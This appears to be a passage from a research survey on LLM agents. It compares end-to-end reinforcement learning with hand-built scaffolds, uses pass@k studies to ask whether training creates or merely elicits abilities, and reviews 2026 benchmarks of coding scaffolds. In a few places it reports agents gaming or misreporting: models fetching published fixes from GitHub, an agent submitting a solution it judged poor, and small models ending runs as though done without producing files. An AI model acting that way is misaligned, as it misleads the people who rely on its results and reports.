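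Moonshot AI reported the largest proportional gain of the three projects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Kimi-Researcher's score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, "almost entirely" through end-to-end reinforcement learning. The trained agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and looks at more than 200 URLs. Moonshot AI does not say whether the model had the same search tools when it scored 8.6%, so some of the gain may come from the tools.

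The gains of 15 and 19 percentage points in a fixed scaffold nearly double the success rate, so they are larger than the marginal differences that Christiano predicted. They can't be used to judge whether end-to-end training matters more than RLHF, because METR's figure of about 25 points for all of OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 came from different tasks and a much weaker starting point. A fixed scaffold can also favour the trained model, which has had thousands of attempts to adapt to that scaffold's commands. A better prompt for the untrained model might close some of the gap.

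### OpenAI's case against hand-built workflows

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that spends five to thirty minutes searching the web and then writes a report. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained its design that month in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. OpenAI gave a version of its o3 reasoning model a browser and a tool for running programs, then trained it end to end on difficult browsing tasks.

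Tobin had worked at a start-up that built agents the usual way. People there drew up a graph of operations in which a language model made the decisions at some steps and human-written logic set the order. He said this produced a prototype quickly, but that it "falls down pretty quickly in the real world", because nobody can anticipate every situation. The models also made their decisions poorly, since they had been trained on tasks that only resembled those decisions. Fulford did not think anyone could write a script as flexible as what the model learned from reacting to live web pages.

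A firm that scripted the supplier comparison would need to add a branch to the script as soon as one website quoted prices only on request. A trained model might already have learned to look for a price list elsewhere. Moonshot AI adds that workflows built from prompts depend on a particular version of a model and need rewriting when the model changes.

Fulford and Tobin still saw uses for hand-written logic. Fulford thought a fixed workflow made sense for a specific, predictable process. Tobin said developers should write firm rules in code, such as one that keeps an agent out of a certain database, rather than try to train them into the model. Fulford also attributed much of the agent's analytical ability to o3 itself and some of its success to live web access.

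They were promoting a product, and they gave no scores for o3 in the same scaffold before the browsing training. Their account is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI chose to do than of how much it helped. Oliver Habryka had predicted that choice in 2023. OpenAI took the same approach with its later ChatGPT agent, which learned to combine its tools through reinforcement learning on thousands of virtual machines, according to Sequoia Capital.

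### Tasks unlike the training tasks

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from different software projects than DeepSWE's training tasks, but in both, the agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. A high score on SWE-bench Verified could mean the agent has become better at long tasks in general, or only at this kind of repair.

Xi and colleagues tested this in five simple environments: the WebShop store, the household game ALFWorld, a search task (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, in one environment at a time and then tested it in all five, with the same ReAct loop throughout. Scores are out of 100.

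| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment where it had trained and about 3 points elsewhere. Training in BabyAI even lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Within WebShop, however, training on only the easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so it had learned how to use the store rather than simply memorizing tasks.

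In 2023, GPT-4 running under Auto-GPT succeeded on 48.5% of a set of ALFWorld tasks. A small model trained on such tasks reached 92%, and although the tests differed in their details, the gap is striking. The claim that training would add little therefore looks clearly wrong for tasks that a developer can train a model on in advance. On unfamiliar tasks, training produced an average gain of 3 points, which is close to the marginal difference that Christiano expected.

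How well the training carries over also depends on what the model practises. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld is more like the laboratory. Skills transferred better when the training environment required more planning and presented more information, and when the model reasoned step by step during training.

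*Rufus-Air* reports more encouraging results from training in a wider range of environments. Its roughly 2,000 training tasks came from a collection covering about 1,000 artificial environments, each with its own tools. After this stage, the model scored 7.8 points higher than before on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 points higher on Tau2-Retail, two separate tests of tool use. Its scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science held steady or rose slightly. The tool-use gains are smaller than those on tasks close to the training set, but larger than most that Xi and colleagues saw after training in a single environment.

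Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results across them. A company can therefore avoid much of the transfer problem by training on more kinds of work. This improves the product but makes the training claim harder to test, because outsiders usually don't know which tasks a company trained on and so can't tell whether a new task is unfamiliar to the model.

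## Did training create the ability to act, or bring out what pretraining had left?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces at least occasionally, so a trained agent's skills might have been in the model all along, as rare behaviour that training made common. In the simulator framing, a base model only writes as whatever character the prompt implies. If those characters already included a persistent, careful worker, training may only have made it the default. But if training built a planner that pretraining had not supplied, the framing explains little about modern agents. The question also matters for Paul Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would add little, because he assumed that models had already learned the useful steps.

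### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers look for hidden abilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose an erratic model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its pass@100 is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A dependable model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest stays at 60% however many attempts it gets. The dependable model is thirty times better with one attempt per task, but the erratic model is ahead from 46 attempts on.

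In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. For example, one success in 64 attempts gives an estimated pass@16 of 25%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested models including Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models generally caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

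The table shows the percentage of 821 competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at different points in its training. None of these problems were in the training set.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in the score for one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the drop in the score for 256 attempts came later. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and three of them left the score for 256 attempts slightly higher than the original model's. So reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but in these experiments it hardly ever expanded it. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original 7B model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those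 23 and no others.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem with a numerical answer may reach the right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the school mathematics problems it solved least often. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning.

Smaller tests have given similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), practitioners compared their own base and trained models on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19, so they cancelled a longer training run.

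These results depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a solution. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore defines elicitation as making behaviour the model could already reach more reliable, and creation as extending what the model can reach. Under this definition, whether training has created an ability depends partly on the number of attempts allowed.

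### Getting the ability out without training

If the ability is already there, a method other than training should be able to bring it out. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they drew text from a model. Their procedure favours solutions to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole. It raises the probability of each complete text to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. To approximate this, it repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to choose between them. It uses no information about which answers are correct.

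With this procedure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 49.6% under ordinary sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On the programming problems in HumanEval, it scored 57.3%, slightly higher than the 53.7% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as a single answer. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, so much of the improvement did not require the procedure.

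In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that makes it write that kind of sentence. The base model then solved problems while the trained model ran alongside it and determined which adjustment to apply and when.

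Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, this combination recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on three mathematics tests. For the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, the score on the school problems rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. On MATH500 it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, well short of the trained model's 95.8%. For models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the method recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use those it already has. They acknowledge that their method may just be worse at capturing what imitation teaches.

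The experiment still needed the trained model to supply the timing, and used that model's output to fit the adjustments. Deciding when to check, carry on or turn back is much of what Seth Herd called executive function, which he had expected scaffolds to provide. So even if the base model could already perform each kind of reasoning step, training supplied the timing, which matters a great deal to an agent.

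### Solutions the original model practically never found

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, uses more steps and a wider range of tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's developers showed it could extend a model's abilities on some two-dimensional letter puzzles where the starting model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes training a model in stages until it completely solved one family of puzzles.

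The gain from ProRL does not seem to extend far into mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test models on problems that their starting model could not solve even with many attempts. It contains 181 school competition problems that at least one of a group of small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, grouped by which models had failed. OpenAI's o4-mini or GPT-5 mini had solved each problem, so none was impossible for a language model. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the model produced with ProRL, did poorly even with 1,024 attempts, as did other models trained by reinforcement learning.

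Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that training can create new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used problems whose usual solutions increasingly exceeded a 256-token limit. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model produced almost no complete solutions in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably found one within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions worked faster at first, especially on easier problems, but reinforcement learning later achieved better results.

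*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) and Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) help explain why some experiments find new abilities and others don't. In the first paper, Llama-3.2-1B learned the component skills of a task, then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for a version that learned directly from worked examples of combinations.

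Qu found that small models that could reliably perform every component skill still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Once a few worked examples had made complete solutions possible, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

This follows because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 15% of the time. If its chance is one in ten thousand, fewer than one group in a thousand does. But as the model gets better at parts of a task during training, complete solutions that almost never occurred can begin to appear, and training can then reward them.

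### Familiar steps, unfamiliar runs

Long tasks make it harder to separate bringing out an ability from creating one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would probably all fail. If training makes it 95% reliable at each step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Judged by pass@1,024, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it could already perform every step.

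Two studies from 2026 tested agents with pass@k while varying how many steps they could take. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it on 200 questions from HotpotQA. They then tested it on 100 new questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. A question might ask for the nationality of a film's director, which the agent can't look up until it knows who the director is.

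With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 and the original solved 77. The gap grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues concluded that training had extended what the agent could do.

Their evidence for this is weak. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, so this training run may not have been very successful. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used.

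Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied four kinds of task: programming over several turns, calling software tools, querying a database, and crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Agents trained by reinforcement learning continued to outperform the original models as the number of attempts increased. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of turns allowed, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original models did better.

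To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those on the ice. When they inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After the mistake, the trained model went on to finish 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of those on the ice, compared with 38.6%. Its advantage appeared mainly in the later part of a run.

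The probabilities support the same conclusion. On a set of command-line tasks, the original model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only somewhat lower probability than its own. But the trained model assigned its whole successful runs a far higher probability than the original did. Part of that difference probably comes from wording, because the calculation includes every token of the agent's reasoning.

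Both studies started from models that had already had post-training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The experiments therefore show what reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks adds to such a model, but they can't show how much of the agent's original skill came from pretraining.

### A hundred attempts at a real task

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value. For an agent, these can differ greatly. If an agent has a 2% chance of correctly ordering a thousand cardboard boxes for a firm, its pass@100 is 87%, but the firm can't let it place a hundred orders and keep only a correct one. An agent also can't take back an email or restore a deleted database that had no backup.

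Even when the agent can practise on a copy of the system, somebody has to pick out the successful attempts. On average, two of the hundred attempts will be right. A checker that accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of the failures will pass about seven, five of them wrong. Thorough tests largely prevent this problem in programming tasks, which is why running DeepSWE 16 times and choosing the best result raised its score so much. The comparison of box suppliers has no such test unless somebody already knows the prices.

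Karan and Du's sampling procedure has a related limitation. It repeatedly goes back and rewrites part of a solution, which is harmless in a mathematics problem but impossible for an agent that has already acted on the earlier text. A scaffold could therefore draw out much of a model's hidden ability where it can undo actions and check results, but elsewhere the model has to get most things right the first time and recover from its mistakes.

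Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent that completes more tasks may still take worse individual actions, which is dangerous when one bad action is irreversible. An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes cannot recover from such an action. During training on the programming task, the average quality of single steps fell even as overall success rose.

### What earlier reinforcement learning lacked

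Reinforcement learning had produced superhuman players of Go and Atari games long before anyone trained language-model agents with it. Those systems did not need a pretrained model, though later agents did. In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao argues that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes" because it now works through language and reasoning, and that a single recipe could handle software engineering, competition mathematics, using a mouse and keyboard, and answering questions at length. Yao, first author on the ReAct paper, had noted in his slides *Language Agents* that earlier agents needed millions of rounds of training and generalized poorly.

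In Yao's account, language pretraining supplied the missing knowledge, and reasoning lets an agent apply it to a new situation. He compares thoughts to empty boxes in a game where one box contains a prize. A player who has seen such boxes in many other games can use them to work out which box to choose, even though opening an empty box wins nothing and adding countless empty boxes ought to make the game harder. A model without pretraining would have no reason to prefer a useful thought to a useless one.

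Yue and colleagues similarly argue that there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go, so a model without pretraining would almost never find one that earned a reward. Pretraining makes success common enough to learn from. They say pretraining also limits the model, because attempts that stray far from familiar text are usually nonsense, and the later training discourages them.

Yao's claim that the recipe generalizes is easier to defend than the claim that each trained agent does. Developers can apply the same recipe to a shop, a household game or a software project, but when Xi and colleagues trained a small model in one environment, its scores in the other environments rose by only about 3 points on average.

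### Creation, selection and reliability

If training creates the ability to act, a trained agent should find solutions that its starting model almost never finds, and it should be able to learn them even when the starting model never succeeds. The controlled puzzles support the first prediction. Qu's results count against the second, because models that never produced a complete solution did not learn to produce one.

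If training instead only selects from whole solutions that the model learned to produce in pretraining, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts, and better sampling should recover most of the gain. This explanation fits the mathematics results well. It fits less well with the multi-step tasks that Zhu and colleagues studied, where more attempts did not let the original models catch up.

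Training may also make rare behaviour reliable, so that a model can complete a sequence of steps it could already take individually. If so, the gains should be larger on longer tasks and appear mostly in recovery from errors, while performance on single steps should change little. Zhu and colleagues found all three patterns, and their study is the best evidence on the question for agents. It favours this explanation, though it used small models and covered four kinds of task. Companies rarely release the base versions of their most capable models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

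On this account, the simulator framing was largely right about where an agent's behaviour comes from. A base model can write as someone who searches, checks and tries again, because people do these things in the text it learned from. But it does so only when the preceding text makes it likely, and seldom for long. Training made this behaviour a lasting tendency of the model itself, whereas the framing had attributed such tendencies only to the characters the model writes. Christiano was also partly right that the useful steps were already there, but he was wrong to expect that making a model reliable at combining them would add little.

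## How much does the scaffold add to a model that has been trained to act?

Training that makes a model reliable over long runs should reduce how much its scaffold adds. In 2026 several research groups tested this by running the same model in different scaffolds. A model can't act without a loop, so nearly all of them compared a simple working scaffold with a more elaborate one. The results ranged from no measurable difference to a gain of tens of percentage points from the elaborate scaffold.

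### Elaborate scaffolds and simple loops

In February 2026 METR checked whether its default scaffolds were limiting models' performance. Sceptics thought it should have used Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. (The Codex that Oliver Habryka discussed in 2023 was an OpenAI model, not this scaffold.) Both give the model lengthy instructions, such as to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and Claude Code also lets it start helper agents.

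METR measured each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several model calls propose actions and several others rate them. It then used bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times, to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favors neither scaffold clearly. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

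METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. The run records suggest another reason the products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use both products interactively, so a test without a user may understate their value. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better. METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be sizeable.

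Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs exactly. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, have long prompts, special tools for editing files, and code that shortens the history when it grows too long. The third, mini-SWE-agent, has a single command-line tool and never shortens the history. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, according to Dickson (2026) in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*.

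The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han separated the 45 that would take a person more than an hour from the other 447. They cut the agents off from the internet, because in early trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub 71% of the time. The table shows the percentage of the 447 tasks solved by each of four of the models. Where there are two figures, the second comes from an exact repeat of the first run.

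| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The intervals for single models are wider, but eight of the twelve pairwise differences between scaffolds are within 5 points. A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have counted as a significant effect on its own.

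Switching scaffolds changed which tasks were solved about as much as rerunning the same scaffold did. On the 45 hard tasks, each changed a median of 13% of outcomes, while switching models changed 26%. The scaffolds weren't reliably better at particular tasks either. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs. The same scaffold solved it both times in five cases, and the other scaffold solved it the second time in seven.

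Liu and Han did find some real effects, but their direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code also cut replies off, but it prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

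*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on private repair tasks and recent programming-contest problems, because answers to public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Each model's two scores differed by 1.25 points, with Claude doing better in deepagents and GPT-5.5 doing better in OpenAI's scaffold.

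With Opus, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse on the 61 repair tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. These differences nearly cancel in the overall average, which weights them by the number of tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the split needs an independent test. The interval around the overall difference, −10.0 to +7.5 points, is too wide to show that the two scaffolds are equivalent.

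An elaborate scaffold can also make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of programming requests, in which each request starts from the code left by the previous ones. No model completed more chains in any of three richer scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. The differences ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in one scaffold to −29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash did worse and broke existing features more often in all three. Seven of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive.

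### Similar scores at different prices

The choice of scaffold affected cost more consistently. With Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, Liu and Han's most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with that model and OpenCode in 36, a difference Liu and Han could not distinguish from chance. But the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

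Most of the cost comes from text that the scaffold sends again and again. Suppose that every call begins with $P$ tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and that each step adds $h$ tokens to the history. Over $n$ steps, the model reads about

$$nP + h\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. $P$ is about 16,600 in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the history term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a short prompt doesn't guarantee a small bill. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code 104. If each step added the same amount of text, those 36% more steps would make the history term about 84% larger. In that experiment, the scaffold with the shortest prompt used the most tokens.

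In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold.

Some of that fortyfold gap probably comes from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. With one of the models, Goose's figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn and OpenCode's to about 26,000. Goose probably could not fit its instructions, tool descriptions and history into 750 tokens, since mini-SWE-agent needs more than that for its instructions and single tool. Vats and Golev list the scaffolds' different accounting among the likely causes.

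Arjmandi ran into the same problem. Some companies' software counts cached text, which the provider stores and charges less for, as input tokens, while other software leaves it out. Arjmandi overlooked this difference in a first version of the paper and overstated some of the costs of deepagents by five to eight times. In the corrected figures, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold with Opus 4.8, and about 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Records are missing for the Opus 4.8 comparison, so it is uncertain even which scaffold cost more.

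### Gaps of 28 points and more

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports much larger differences on questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. It compares ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. One has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools, and the other assigns planning, acting and rating to separate calls. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's service.

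| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted before the test that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap between ReAct and the scaffold with separate roles did shrink from Haiku to Opus, Anthropic's smallest and largest models in the test, but only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus had the widest gap of all, with 56% correct in ReAct and 84% with separate roles.

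The 28-point gap reflects more than the structure of the loop. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct in Starace's regression, so the search tool may have mattered more than the planning. If the spoiled attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which removed one of the main things that reinforcement learning had taught them.

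The scaffold's structure itself did lower Haiku's accuracy. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6% in the scaffold that plans everything first, well below its score in the scaffold that had the same tools but separate roles.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made the broadest claim for scaffolds. They analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. It records both accuracy and cost, and it usually runs a model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the particular test. They began with a regression of the form

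$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b + \beta \log c,$$

where $p$ is an agent's accuracy, $c$ is its cost, and $\alpha_b$ is a constant for each benchmark $b$ that allows for its difficulty. The left side gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. This regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that cost and benchmark explained about half of the variance. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each model, or alternatively one for each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the fit more.

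This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The regression controls for cost, which removes some of the difference between models because better models tend to be more expensive. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so their terms can fit that benchmark alone, while a model's term has to fit all of them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results are relative to the general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. With a worse baseline, the specialized scaffolds would have looked even better.

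*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found the opposite, that the model mattered more than the scaffold, using a different regression that predicts the raw score and does not hold cost constant. The gap between its best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between its best and worst scaffolds. But this regression gives each scaffold one average effect, so if a scaffold helps one model and hurts another, as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's experiment, the two effects cancel out.

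The widest gap between scaffolds for a recent leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can always solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the text the model can see at each step. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies. Both scores are from the same day, so further training can't explain the 37-point difference. But OpenAI designed both the model and the context features, and another company's model might gain less from them.

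### Whether better models gain less

Scaffolds made a large difference to older models on SWE-bench Verified. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's score ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. In the benchmark's public results, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between two scaffolds narrowed with a newer model. OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

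Hu and colleagues then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. In the Qwen family, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode helped the weakest model little and the middle ones more, and with the strongest the two scaffolds scored 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complicated scaffold and a strong one doesn't need it. The Qwen trend is suggestive but small, a drop in OpenCode's lead from about 18 tasks to 8.

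On more open-ended work, they saw the reverse. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program and must write the source code for an equivalent one from scratch. Only the latest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised their scores by 8.8 and 7.3 points, and Claude Code by 9.5 and 7.6. So whether a better model gains less from its scaffold seems to depend on the task, as in Starace's results.

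To find out what produced these gains, Hu and colleagues added one feature at a time to mini-SWE-agent. Special tools for reading and editing files raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents for studying the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the result added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helper agents with general software roles, such as designing or testing, lowered both scores. People who knew what ProgramBench requires had chosen the useful roles. Similarly, people who had read failed runs wrote the hints that improved CORE-Agent in 2024.

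These features mainly changed how the agents explored. While rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent tried the original program 133 times, ran short of steps and passed 25% of the tests. With all the features added, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, it explored too little in mini-SWE-agent, trying the original only 3 times before writing its own version, and passed 62% of the tests. With the added features, it made 45 trials and passed 75%. Even an extensively trained model could misjudge how much it needed to find out, at least with its extended reasoning switched off, as it was throughout this study.

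For very small models, the scaffold can determine whether a run produces any of the required files. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, gave 18 file-producing tasks to four models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Of 357 usable runs in five scaffolds, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of these ended normally, as though the work were done. The share of runs that produced none was 6% in Mingbird, a scaffold that Wang and Huang built for small models, and 69% in mini-SWE-agent.

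Mingbird's central feature is a set of checks that must pass before a model can mark a task as finished. Switching these checks off made no clear difference to the average score at any model size. Removing a much simpler rule, which stops the model from repeating the same action, cut the smallest model's score by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 and left 8 of the 18 tasks with no output. The agents on CORE-Bench had also wasted their budgets by repeating failed actions.

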